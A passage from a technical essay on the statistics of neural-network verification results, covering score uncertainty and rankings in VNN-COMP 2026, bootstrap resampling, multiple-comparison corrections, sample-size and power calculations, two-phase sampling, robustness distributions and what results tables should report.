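Le and Cao's results apply most directly to people who verify ordinarily trained networks. A developer who retrains such a network on the same data and reaches the same accuracy cannot assume that the certified fraction will stay the same. Le and Cao also warn against training several networks and keeping the most robust, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune. Their objection is sound when the aim is to compare training methods, but a developer who needs only one network can reasonably choose the best of ten, as long as they measure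 the certified fraction they report on a fresh set of images. On MNIST, the high correlations between the two halves suggest that most of the chosen network's advantage would carry over to the new images.

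## How uncertainty carries into total scores and rankings

A competition combines the results from many benchmarks into one total score and ranks the tools by it. The uncertainty in each benchmark's results affects the total by an amount that depends on the scoring rules.

### What one instance is worth

In VNN-COMP, a correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unresolved instance earns nothing. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across the 24 benchmarks of the main track. A tool with negative points on a benchmark gets zero for it.

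Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight of 100 points, so an instance in a small benchmark counts for much more than one in a large benchmark. Each of the 12 instances in cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, is worth 8.3 points, compared with 0.09 for each of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, the sentence classification benchmark.

Suppose a tool makes no errors and solves a share $p_b$ of the instances like those in benchmark $b$, which has $n_b$ of them, while a rival solves everything. If the instances are independent, the tool's total score $S$ has variance

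$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = 100^2 \sum_b \frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}$$

With $p_b = 0.8$ on all 24 benchmarks, the standard error is 26 points. The small benchmarks contribute most of this, because $n_b$ is in the denominator:

| Benchmark | Instances | Value of one instance | Share of all instances | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 12 | 8.3 points | 0.4% | 19.5% |
| VGGNet-16 | 18 | 5.6 points | 0.5% | 13.0% |
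| ACAS Xu | 186 | 0.5 points | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 0.09 points | 32.0% | 0.2% |

The 3,373 instances in the main track are therefore only as informative as about 1,350 equally weighted ones. If the organisers instead counted every correct verdict equally, safeNLP alone would supply almost a third of the total. The choice of weighting also affects the ranking. Bright has more correct verdicts than NNV (2,048 to 1,991), but finished two places lower because it entered only 11 benchmarks and scored zero on the rest.

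### The top two in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2344.0 points, and Vibecheck came second with 2278.6. The results that Ladner and colleagues list for each benchmark show where the gap of about 65 points comes from:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100 | 61.1 | +38.9 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 100 | 86.8 | +13.2 |
| VGGNet-16 | 100 | 88.9 | +11.1 |
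| Vision transformers | 61.5 | 55.5 | +6.0 |
| Databases and video streaming | 100 | 94.8 | +5.2 |
| Object detection | 100 | 97.0 | +3.0 |
| Power grids | 100 | 97.1 | +2.9 |
| Malware classification | 100 | 98.7 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 98.8 | +1.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.4 | 100 | −0.6 |
| SoundnessBench | 83.0 | 100 | −17.0 |
| 13 other benchmarks | equal | equal | 0 |

α,β-CROWN leads on nine benchmarks and Vibecheck on two. A sign test, which works like McNemar's test with benchmarks in place of instances, gives a p-value of 0.065 for this split.

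The sign test ignores the size of the differences, which vary a lot. The traffic-sign benchmark, with its nine combinations of image and network, accounts for 60% of the lead. If we treat the 24 differences as a random sample from a wider population of possible benchmarks, their standard deviation of 9.3 points gives their sum a standard error of $9.3 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 46$ points. The 95% interval for the total gap is then 65 ± 90, or 65 ± 95 with the wider multiplier appropriate for 24 observations. Both intervals include zero. Without the traffic signs, the gap would be 26 ± 54.

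These intervals are rough because the differences, which include one large value and 13 zeros, are far from normally distributed. The assumption of random sampling is also doubtful, since participants propose and vote on benchmarks. α,β-CROWN trails Vibecheck by 2 points in total on the seven of the 24 benchmarks that its team proposed or co-proposed, so those results don't suggest an unfair advantage. Its largest lead over Vibecheck on a benchmark from Vibecheck's developers is the 11 points on VGGNet-16.

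The competition also has an extended track of six benchmarks, in which α,β-CROWN leads on two and ties on four. Adding these makes the split 11 to 2, with a p-value of 0.02, while the gap becomes 91 ± 104. The evidence that α,β-CROWN leads on more benchmarks is therefore stronger than the evidence about its average lead. The p-value warrants caution, however, if someone adds the extended track only after seeing an inconclusive result from the first.

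A third tool can also change the gap, because scores on each benchmark are scaled relative to the best tool. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, against 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. If ACT had not entered, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 90.2, and the total gap would have been 69 points instead of 65. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most instances with known counterexamples.

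### One wrong verdict

Vibecheck scored higher than α,β-CROWN on SoundnessBench, although it solved 53 of the 60 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 59. α,β-CROWN lost 150 points for a wrong answer on the remaining instance, which left it with $590 - 150 = 440$ points (83.0 after scaling) to Vibecheck's 530. The wrong answer was probably an invalid counterexample, because the organisers would need a valid counterexample from another tool to reject a proof, and no other tool has a correct verdict on this instance.

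If α,β-CROWN had returned no verdict on the instance, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8. Its overall lead would have been 92 points, so this one verdict reduced its lead by 27 points.

The penalty is meant to deter guessing. If a tool is right with probability $p$, answering has a positive expected value only when

$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad p > 93.75\%$$

This is reasonable for programs that claim to give proofs, but it makes the total depend heavily on where a rare error happens. α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct verdicts and one wrong one. If it had given a wrong answer on cersyve, it would have lost all 100 points there and finished behind Vibecheck. Changing one correct verdict to a wrong one would have left it with 12.5 points on VGGNet-16, or with 20 points on an image-generation benchmark with 21 instances, and either change would also have put it behind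 Vibecheck overall. The same change on safeNLP would have lowered its score by 1.5 points.

Lower in the ranking, wrong verdicts decided third place. PyRAT finished with 1813.6 points and NeuralSAT with 1725.5. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong verdicts on safeNLP, which reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had left those instances unresolved, it would have scored 89.2 there and beaten PyRAT overall by about one point. The 86 errors may well share a single cause, so treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty. A rule about borderline counterexamples can also change the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues note that NNV and nnenum swapped places in 2025 under an alternative scoring scheme.

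### Resampling the competition

A formula for the uncertainty of a rank would be complicated, because ranks depend on penalties, scaling and every other tool. The bootstrap gets around this by simulating many similar competitions from the published results:

1. For each benchmark, draw as many instances as it contains, at random and with replacement. Some instances then appear several times and others not at all. All tools get the same drawn instances.
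2. Calculate each tool's points, including penalties, scale the benchmark scores again and rank the tools by their totals.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each tool takes each rank.

This procedure keeps the 24 benchmarks and varies only their instances. It answers the question of whether the ranking would hold if the same proposers had drawn other instances in the same way. (For ACAS Xu, which has no random step, that question makes little sense.)

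SoundnessBench shows why recalculating the scores matters. The instance with α,β-CROWN's wrong verdict can appear any number of times in a resample:

| Copies of the instance | Probability | Typical difference on SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | +10 |
| 1 | 37% | −17 |
| 2 | 19% | −46 |
| 3 | 6% | −77 |
| 4 or more | 2% | −100 |

These differences have a standard deviation of about 28 points. On the other 23 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN leads by 82 points, with a standard error of about 14 if the two tools disagree on as few instances as the published results allow. The single wrong verdict therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variance in the total gap. By this rough calculation, Vibecheck finishes ahead in about 4% of the resampled competitions, nearly always because the wrong verdict appears three or more times.

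The second method draws 24 whole benchmarks with replacement and keeps all their instances. It addresses the broader question of whether the ranking would hold on a different set of benchmarks of the same general kind. About 36% of these resamples omit the traffic signs, and in those α,β-CROWN's lead is much smaller. Vibecheck finishes ahead in about 6% of all resamples. Resampling the instances inside each drawn benchmark as well would count some of the uncertainty twice, because the differences between benchmarks already reflect which instances they contain.

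*Competitions in AI* (Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues, 2023) applied the bootstrap to 17 competition tracks in SAT solving, automated planning and image recognition. The main track of the 2016 SAT Competition had 29 solvers and 500 instances. The official winner came first in 38% of 10,000 resamples, and 16 different solvers came first at least once.

They also removed one instance at a time from the original list. In that track, 164 of these removals changed the ranking, and 36 of those changed the order of the top three. In another SAT track, which had 5,000 instances, only 30 removals changed the ranking. The winner of that track was also clearly ahead in the bootstrap, though four solvers tied for second place.

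Like VNN-COMP, the planning competition grouped its instances, with 14 problem domains of 20 instances each in every track. Fawcett and colleagues resampled within the domains, as in the first method above. In one track the official winner came first in 84% of resamples and the runner-up in 15%. They did not resample whole domains, so these figures do not show how the planners would rank on other kinds of problems.

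The top two places in VNN-COMP 2026 look more stable than those in the main SAT track. α,β-CROWN would stay first if any single instance or benchmark were removed, and it would still lead by 2 points without the three benchmarks on which it gained the most.

### Thirteen tools make 78 pairs

Thirteen tools form $13 \times 12/2 = 78$ pairs. If all the tools were equally good and someone tested every pair at the 5% level, about four pairs would look significantly different by chance. Testing every pair on each of the 24 benchmarks would take 1,872 tests and produce about 94 false findings.

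The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 78 pairs, each p-value would have to be below 0.00064. In McNemar's exact test, a tool that solves everything another solves would then have to solve 12 additional instances, instead of six, for the difference to be significant.

A reader who only wants to know which tools are clearly behind the winner can make 12 comparisons instead. Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's but still limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/12, the second with 0.05/11, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that tool and all the remaining ones count as tied with the winner.

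On CIFAR-100, for example, eight tools besides α,β-CROWN solved at least one instance. Seven of the eight comparisons with α,β-CROWN have p-values of 0.0000002 or less, well below the significance threshold. The comparison with Vibecheck has a p-value of 0.5, so Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN share first place.

Fawcett and colleagues used Holm's method with bootstrap p-values. For each rival, the p-value was the share of resamples in which the winner did no better than that rival. In the main SAT track, 17 of the 29 solvers tied for first place.

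Their correction is probably too lenient because it treats the winner as if it had been chosen in advance, when the same data determine which solver wins. If two solvers are equally good, one will almost always be ahead, and a one-sided 5% test in favour of whichever is ahead will be significant about 10% of the time. Doubling the p-value allows for this when comparing two solvers. For α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the 4% from resampling instances becomes 8%, and the 6% from resampling benchmarks becomes about 11%. Neither is significant at the 5% level, even before considering that 11 other tools could also have won.

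### A winner under fixed rules

The organisers might reply that they need no statistical inference to name a winner, because under the agreed rules the higher score wins, and 2344.0 is higher than 2278.6. A 17-way tie would also be an odd result for a competition. Fawcett and colleagues accept much of this, and do not argue that the SAT organisers should have awarded 17 gold medals or that the official winner did not deserve first place.

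For the fixed list, α,β-CROWN's win also looks secure against ordinary run-to-run variance. If a second run left one previously solved instance unresolved on each of the 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN would lose about 43 points of its lead and still win by about 22. Only a new wrong verdict on a very small benchmark could easily reverse the result.

The reply does not cover later uses of the ranking. An engineer who picks α,β-CROWN over Vibecheck for a new network because α,β-CROWN won is predicting how the tools will perform on instances outside the list, and that prediction depends on which benchmarks resemble the engineer's problem. For a binarised traffic-sign network, the choice has some support, since α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances to Vibecheck's 22. For collision avoidance, the competition gives no reason to prefer either tool, since both solved all 186 instances of ACAS Xu.

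## How many instances a claim needs and what to report

Before running any verifier, an author can calculate how many instances a claim needs. The formula depends on whether the goal is to estimate the percentage of instances one verifier solves or to show that one verifier solves more than another.

### Choosing the width of an interval

To estimate a fraction to within $h$ either way, set the half-width of the simple 95% interval equal to $h$ and solve for $n$:

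$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, but $p = 0.5$ gives the largest $n$ and is therefore a safe choice.

| Half-width | Instances if $p$ = 50% | Instances if $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

If the instances come in clusters, these numbers need to be multiplied by the design effect. The formula is unreliable near 100%, where it is better to start from the failure rate. For example, 299 successes in a row give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

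### Detecting a gap between two verifiers

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two verifiers run on the same instances, power depends on the true gap $\delta$ between their solved fractions and on the discordant share $D$, the share of instances that exactly one of them solves.

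The scores of 1, −1 and 0 behind the paired standard error have mean $\delta$ and variance $D - \delta^2$. With no real gap the variance would be $D$, so an observed gap has to exceed $1.96\sqrt{D/n}$ to be significant. For this to happen in 80% of samples, the true gap must lie another $0.84\sqrt{(D-\delta^2)/n}$ above that threshold. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

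Zarathu gives a few lines of R code for this formula, based on a 1987 article by R. J. Connor. Stata's *power pairedproportions* command does the same kind of calculation.

If the true gap is three percentage points, $n$ is 434 when 5% of instances are discordant (4% in A's favour and 1% in B's) and 1,306 when 15% are discordant (9% and 6%). Under VNN-COMP's six-hour limit, a benchmark of 434 instances would allow about 50 seconds per instance, and one of 1,306 would allow about 17.

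| True gap | 5% discordant | 15% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 11,770 | 23,540 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,940 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 430 | 1,310 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 155 | 470 | 940 |
| 10 points | impossible | 115 | 235 |

The discordant share can't be smaller than the gap between the two solved fractions. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which deals with medical tests on the same patients, uses the share expected for two independent tests as the upper end of the range. For solved fractions of 63% and 60%, the range is 3% to 47%, which requires about 260 to 4,130 instances. A pilot run or published results can narrow the range. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026, the discordant share was 1% between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck and 11.5% between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

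Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy*, recommend setting the gap in the formula to the smallest difference that would matter in practice. This guards against a sample so large that a trivial difference becomes significant. The gap should not come from a pilot, because the gap observed in a small sample is mostly noise.

The formula slightly overestimates the power of McNemar's exact test. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* explains how to get the exact power by calculating the probability that the test rejects equality for each possible number of discordant pairs, then averaging these probabilities, weighted by how likely each number is. For 434 instances and 5% discordance, the exact power is about 77%, so one would need roughly 30 more instances. The mid-p version hardly has this problem. In calculations by Fagerland and colleagues, it needed at most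 three more pairs than the normal approximation.

When the number of instances in a benchmark is fixed, one can instead calculate the smallest gap that the test detects with 80% power. With 200 instances and 10% discordance, that gap is about 6 points. With 60 instances and 12% discordance, as on Challenging Certified Training, the exact test has only about 72% power even if every discordant instance favours the same verifier.

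Ranking many tools takes more instances than comparing two. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (2019) extends Campelo and Takahashi's method to any number of algorithms. Comparing 13 tools with each other involves 78 pairs. The Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.41, so detecting a three-point gap at 15% discordance takes about 3,000 instances.

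### New instances or repeated runs

Suppose there is enough computing time for 200 runs. One could run a verifier once on 200 instances, or twice on 100. To compare these, split the variance of a solved fraction into an instance part, $\sigma_I^2$, and a run part, $\sigma_R^2$. If instance $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being solved in a given run, $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ across instances and $\sigma_R^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $n$ instances and $k$ runs on each,

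$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nk}$$

Now fix the total number of runs at $B = nk$. Replacing $n$ by $B/k$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{k\,\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2}{B}$$

Increasing $k$ raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so one run on each of $B$ instances is always best. Campelo and Takahashi credit this result to Mauro Birattari, but object that single runs show little about how an algorithm behaves on each instance, which matters to someone trying to improve the algorithm.

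For a difference between two verifiers, the same formula holds with different values. The run part is then the sum of both verifiers' run parts, while pairing usually makes the instance part smaller than for a single fraction. Take the earlier example of a verifier that always solves 56% of instances and solves another 8% half the time. A second verifier has the same uncertain instances but never solves 2% that the first always does. The standard errors in percentage points are:

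| Runs per verifier | First verifier's fraction | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 instances, once | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 instances, twice | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 200 instances, once | 3.5 | 1.7 |

A second run on the same instances hardly improves the single fraction but noticeably improves the difference. New instances are better for both.

Miller gives a sample-size formula that includes repeats. If $\omega^2$ is the instance part of the difference and each verifier runs $k$ times,

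$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/k + \sigma_B^2/k\right)}{\delta^2}$$

In the example, detecting the two-point gap takes about 1,170 instances with one run each, or 780 with two runs each. The second option uses fewer instances but more runs per verifier (1,550 instead of 1,170).

Repeats are worth considering when new instances are expensive to obtain, for example because someone has to write each property by hand. If preparing an instance costs $c_0$ and running it costs $c_1$, two runs per instance beat one when

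$$\frac{c_0}{c_1} > \frac{2\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_R^2}$$

For the first verifier's fraction, the right-hand side is 22, so an instance would have to take more than 22 times as long to prepare as to run. For the difference, the right-hand side is about 1. Repeats are also the only option when no instances can be added, as with ACAS Xu.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the same two parts for language models, calling them data noise and prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the questions or averaging over many answers per question reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

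Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in Wang's comparisons. For verifiers, prediction noise is probably smaller than data noise, since most instances have a $p_i$ of almost 0 or 1. Verifiers may be more like language models at a low temperature, which makes answers less random. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, Wang found that data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8.

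Repeated runs on the same questions cannot measure data noise. In Wang's example, two models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and the two-question lead would mean little even if neither model's answers changed between runs.

Running a verifier twice gives an estimate of its run part. If the verifier solves $f$ of $n$ instances in only one of the two runs, the estimate is $f/(2n)$, so four such instances in 100 give 0.02. Comparing the two totals is less precise because they may agree by chance. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from individual questions. Like the earlier formula for the solved count, this method assumes that chance affects each instance independently.

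A shorter cutoff also allows more instances within the same compute budget. Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs to 100 seconds, and the same reduction in compute would allow six times as many images, reducing the standard error by a factor of about 2.5.

### Two-phase sampling

A plain random sample wastes some of its precision on images that a quick method could have settled. Two-phase sampling runs the quick methods on everything and keeps the slow verifier for a random part of what remains. For a test set of 10,000 images, it could work like this:

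1. Classify all 10,000 images, attack the correctly classified ones, and compute fast incomplete bounds. Suppose this settles 8,000 images, of which 5,500 are verified and 2,500 are misclassified or have a counterexample.
2. Draw 200 of the remaining 2,000 images at random, with a published seed.
3. Run the complete verifier on these 200. Suppose it verifies 120, or 60%.
4. Combine the two phases, weighting the sample by the share of images it represents.

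The estimated certified fraction is $55\% + 0.20 \times 60\% = 67\%$. Only the second term has sampling error as an estimate for this test set, and the weight of 0.20 shrinks it:

$$SE = 0.20\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} = 0.7 \text{ points}$$

A plain random sample of 200 images would have a standard error of 3.3 points, but comparing the two-phase design with that sample overstates the advantage of two-phase sampling, because only about 40 of the 200 images would be hard. A plain sample would need 1,000 images to include 200 hard ones, and its standard error would be 1.5 points. Two-phase sampling therefore roughly halves the error for the same amount of slow verification.

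The weight also reduces the effect of timeouts. If the complete verifier leaves 10 of the 200 images unresolved, the possible range widens by one percentage point (5% of 20%). For a claim about new images, the standard error rises to 0.8 percentage points.

The estimate is for the quick methods followed by the complete verifier. If the complete verifier ran alone, it might time out on a few of the images that the quick methods settled. The 200 images in the second step must also be drawn at random, since picking those with the most promising bounds would bias the result upwards.

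Two-phase sampling saves less in a comparison of two verifiers that share the same quick methods. The verifiers cannot disagree on images that both settle in the first phase, so these images already add almost nothing to the error of the difference. The comparison needs about as many hard images as it would without two-phase sampling, which saves only the time spent on easy ones.

### Robustness distributions

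All of these designs estimate a percentage at one radius, and which network looks better can depend on the radius chosen. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore look for each image's critical radius, the largest at which the network is provably robust. The distribution of these radii gives the share of images for which the network is robust at any given radius.

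They use binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, starting in the middle and discarding half the remaining range after each verdict. A timeout could delay this search, so they also run two radii in parallel. The other run is unnecessary if the verifier proves robustness at the larger radius or finds a counterexample at the smaller one. Running them in parallel reduced the average waiting time per image from 9,781 seconds to 6,717 but increased processor time from 10,162 seconds to 12,750.

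Bosman and colleagues applied the method to 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 training and first 100 test images. Two of the networks changed places on the training images:

| Radius | Network relu_4_1024 | Network net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 93% robust | 100% robust |
| 0.04 | 66% robust | 49% robust |

With more than 90 images per network, both gaps are statistically significant even if one treats the two results as independent. A paper that reported only one of these radii would have named a different winner depending on which it chose.

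Each point on the curve is still a fraction of about 100 images, so it has the usual sampling error. A standard 95% band for a whole curve from 100 images extends 13.6 percentage points either way, so differences between curves can go undetected. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images and suggest that the training set is enough for judging a network's robustness. But the average critical radius was smaller on the test images for ten networks and equal, after rounding, for the other two. All 12 networks used the same images, so this could reflect a harder set of test images, but it makes the suggestion less certain.

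Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. With about 100 images, the test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. When they repeated the analysis for five networks with 400 new images each, the test rejected it. They consider the test too strict for large samples and for radii measured in fixed steps. Alternatively, the distribution may be only approximately log-normal, with 100 images too few to detect the difference.

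Timeouts limit the method on harder networks. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, between 30% and 62% of test images had no verdict at any radius, depending on how the network was trained. Bosman and colleagues left that network out of their further analysis.

### The robustness margin

*Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, reduces the distribution to one number. A researcher chooses an acceptable failure share $\sigma$, such as 5%, and reports the radius that the remaining 95% of correctly classified images withstand. The margin leaves out misclassified images, so a paper should give the network's accuracy next to it.

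They propose two confidence intervals. The first assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Its limits are two of the critical radii, ranked from smallest to largest. The number of images with radii below the true 5% point follows a binomial distribution, which determines which two ranks to use. For 200 images, the 95% interval runs from the 5th-smallest radius to the 17th-smallest. An image whose critical radius is clearly larger than the 17th-smallest doesn't need an exact value, which could save many runs.

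The second interval assumes a log-normal distribution, whose 5% point is calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. This uses all the images and gives a narrower interval, but only if the assumption holds in the lower tail, where few images fall.

Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both methods on three MNIST networks with up to 1,000 images each. They drew 1,000 random samples at each sample size and checked whether two networks' intervals overlapped. The first method needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust network reliably, and the log-normal method needed about 100. These numbers apply to the gaps between those networks, and networks closer in robustness would need more images. The log-normal assumption also needs checking for each new network, since Bosman and colleagues found that it failed for most adversarially trained networks.

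Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding images until the two intervals no longer overlap. However, their experiments measured the error rate separately at each sample size, and stopping at the first separation makes a false positive more likely. Campelo and Takahashi criticise earlier work on algorithm comparison for the same mistake. With an ordinary 5% test, checking ten times as the data accumulate raises the false-positive rate to about 19%. Requiring non-overlapping intervals is stricter, so the rate should be lower here, but it would still grow with every check. Fixing the sample size in advance, or dividing the 5% among a planned number of checks, prevents this increase.

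### What a results table should contain

A percentage alone does not let readers repeat any of these calculations. They need the following:

| Item to report | What readers can do with it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of verified, falsified, misclassified and unresolved instances | calculate intervals and the range left open by timeouts | existing logs |
| Discordant pairs in each direction | test the difference | both verifiers' logs |
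| Interval method and test | compare results between papers | a sentence |
| Sampling rule, filters and clusters | see which inputs the result describes | a sentence |
| Search seeds, training seeds and number of networks | see which kinds of chance the result covers | existing records |
| Number of runs and changed verdicts | estimate run-to-run variance | a second run |
| Cutoff, hardware, precision and software versions | repeat the experiment | existing records |

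An invented comparison shows the difference this makes. A typical paper might print:

| Verifier | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0% |
| New verifier | **63.0%** |

The fuller version would be:

| | Baseline | New verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 120 of 200 | 126 of 200 |
| Misclassified or falsified | 54 | 54 |
| Unresolved after 100 seconds | 26 | 20 |
| Certified fraction (95% Wilson interval) | 60.0% (53.1–66.5%) | 63.0% (56.1–69.4%) |
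| Possible robust share of the sample | 60–73% | 63–73% |
| Verified by this verifier only | 5 | 11 |
| Verified in a second run | 121 (3 verdicts changed) | 125 (3 verdicts changed) |

*Difference: 3.0 points, 95% paired interval −0.9 to 6.9, exact McNemar p = 0.21. Images: 200 random CIFAR-10 test images (sampling seed 7), misclassified ones included, radius 2/255. One network, training seed 0. Search seeds 1 and 2. Verifier settings fixed on training images. One A10G GPU, single precision, software versions in the code repository.*

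The new verifier appears three points better in the first table, but according to the second it could be anywhere from slightly worse to almost seven points better on this network. With 8% discordance and 80% power, 200 images are enough to detect a gap of about 5.6 points, but detecting a three-point gap would take about 700.

### What the extra information costs

An obvious objection is that verification already takes days and few groups can afford to multiply their experiments. But most of the items in the fuller table need no new runs. Anyone who has compared two verifiers on the same images already has the counts and the discordant pairs, and the intervals and tests take seconds to calculate. Chandrahas designed *evalci* for exactly this situation. It reads a table with one row per item and runs on a laptop without a GPU. (Its simplest power formula treats the two programs as independent,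 so for verifiers it would usually ask for too many instances. A simulation option allows for correlation.)

The time needed for new runs varies widely. At the 47 seconds per instance that Kaulen and colleagues measured for one training method, a second run on 200 images would take 2.6 hours, and a first run on 700 images about nine hours. A robustness distribution takes far more computation, about 3.5 processor hours per image for the MNIST networks of Bosman and colleagues. Training and verifying ten networks instead of one takes ten times the computation.

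The claim determines which of these runs are worth doing. Authors who compare two verifiers on one network should use the time to test more images, and those who compare training methods should use it to train with more seeds, even if each network is then tested on fewer images. Authors who don't have time for either can still publish the existing result with its interval and limit the claim to the network and images they tested.
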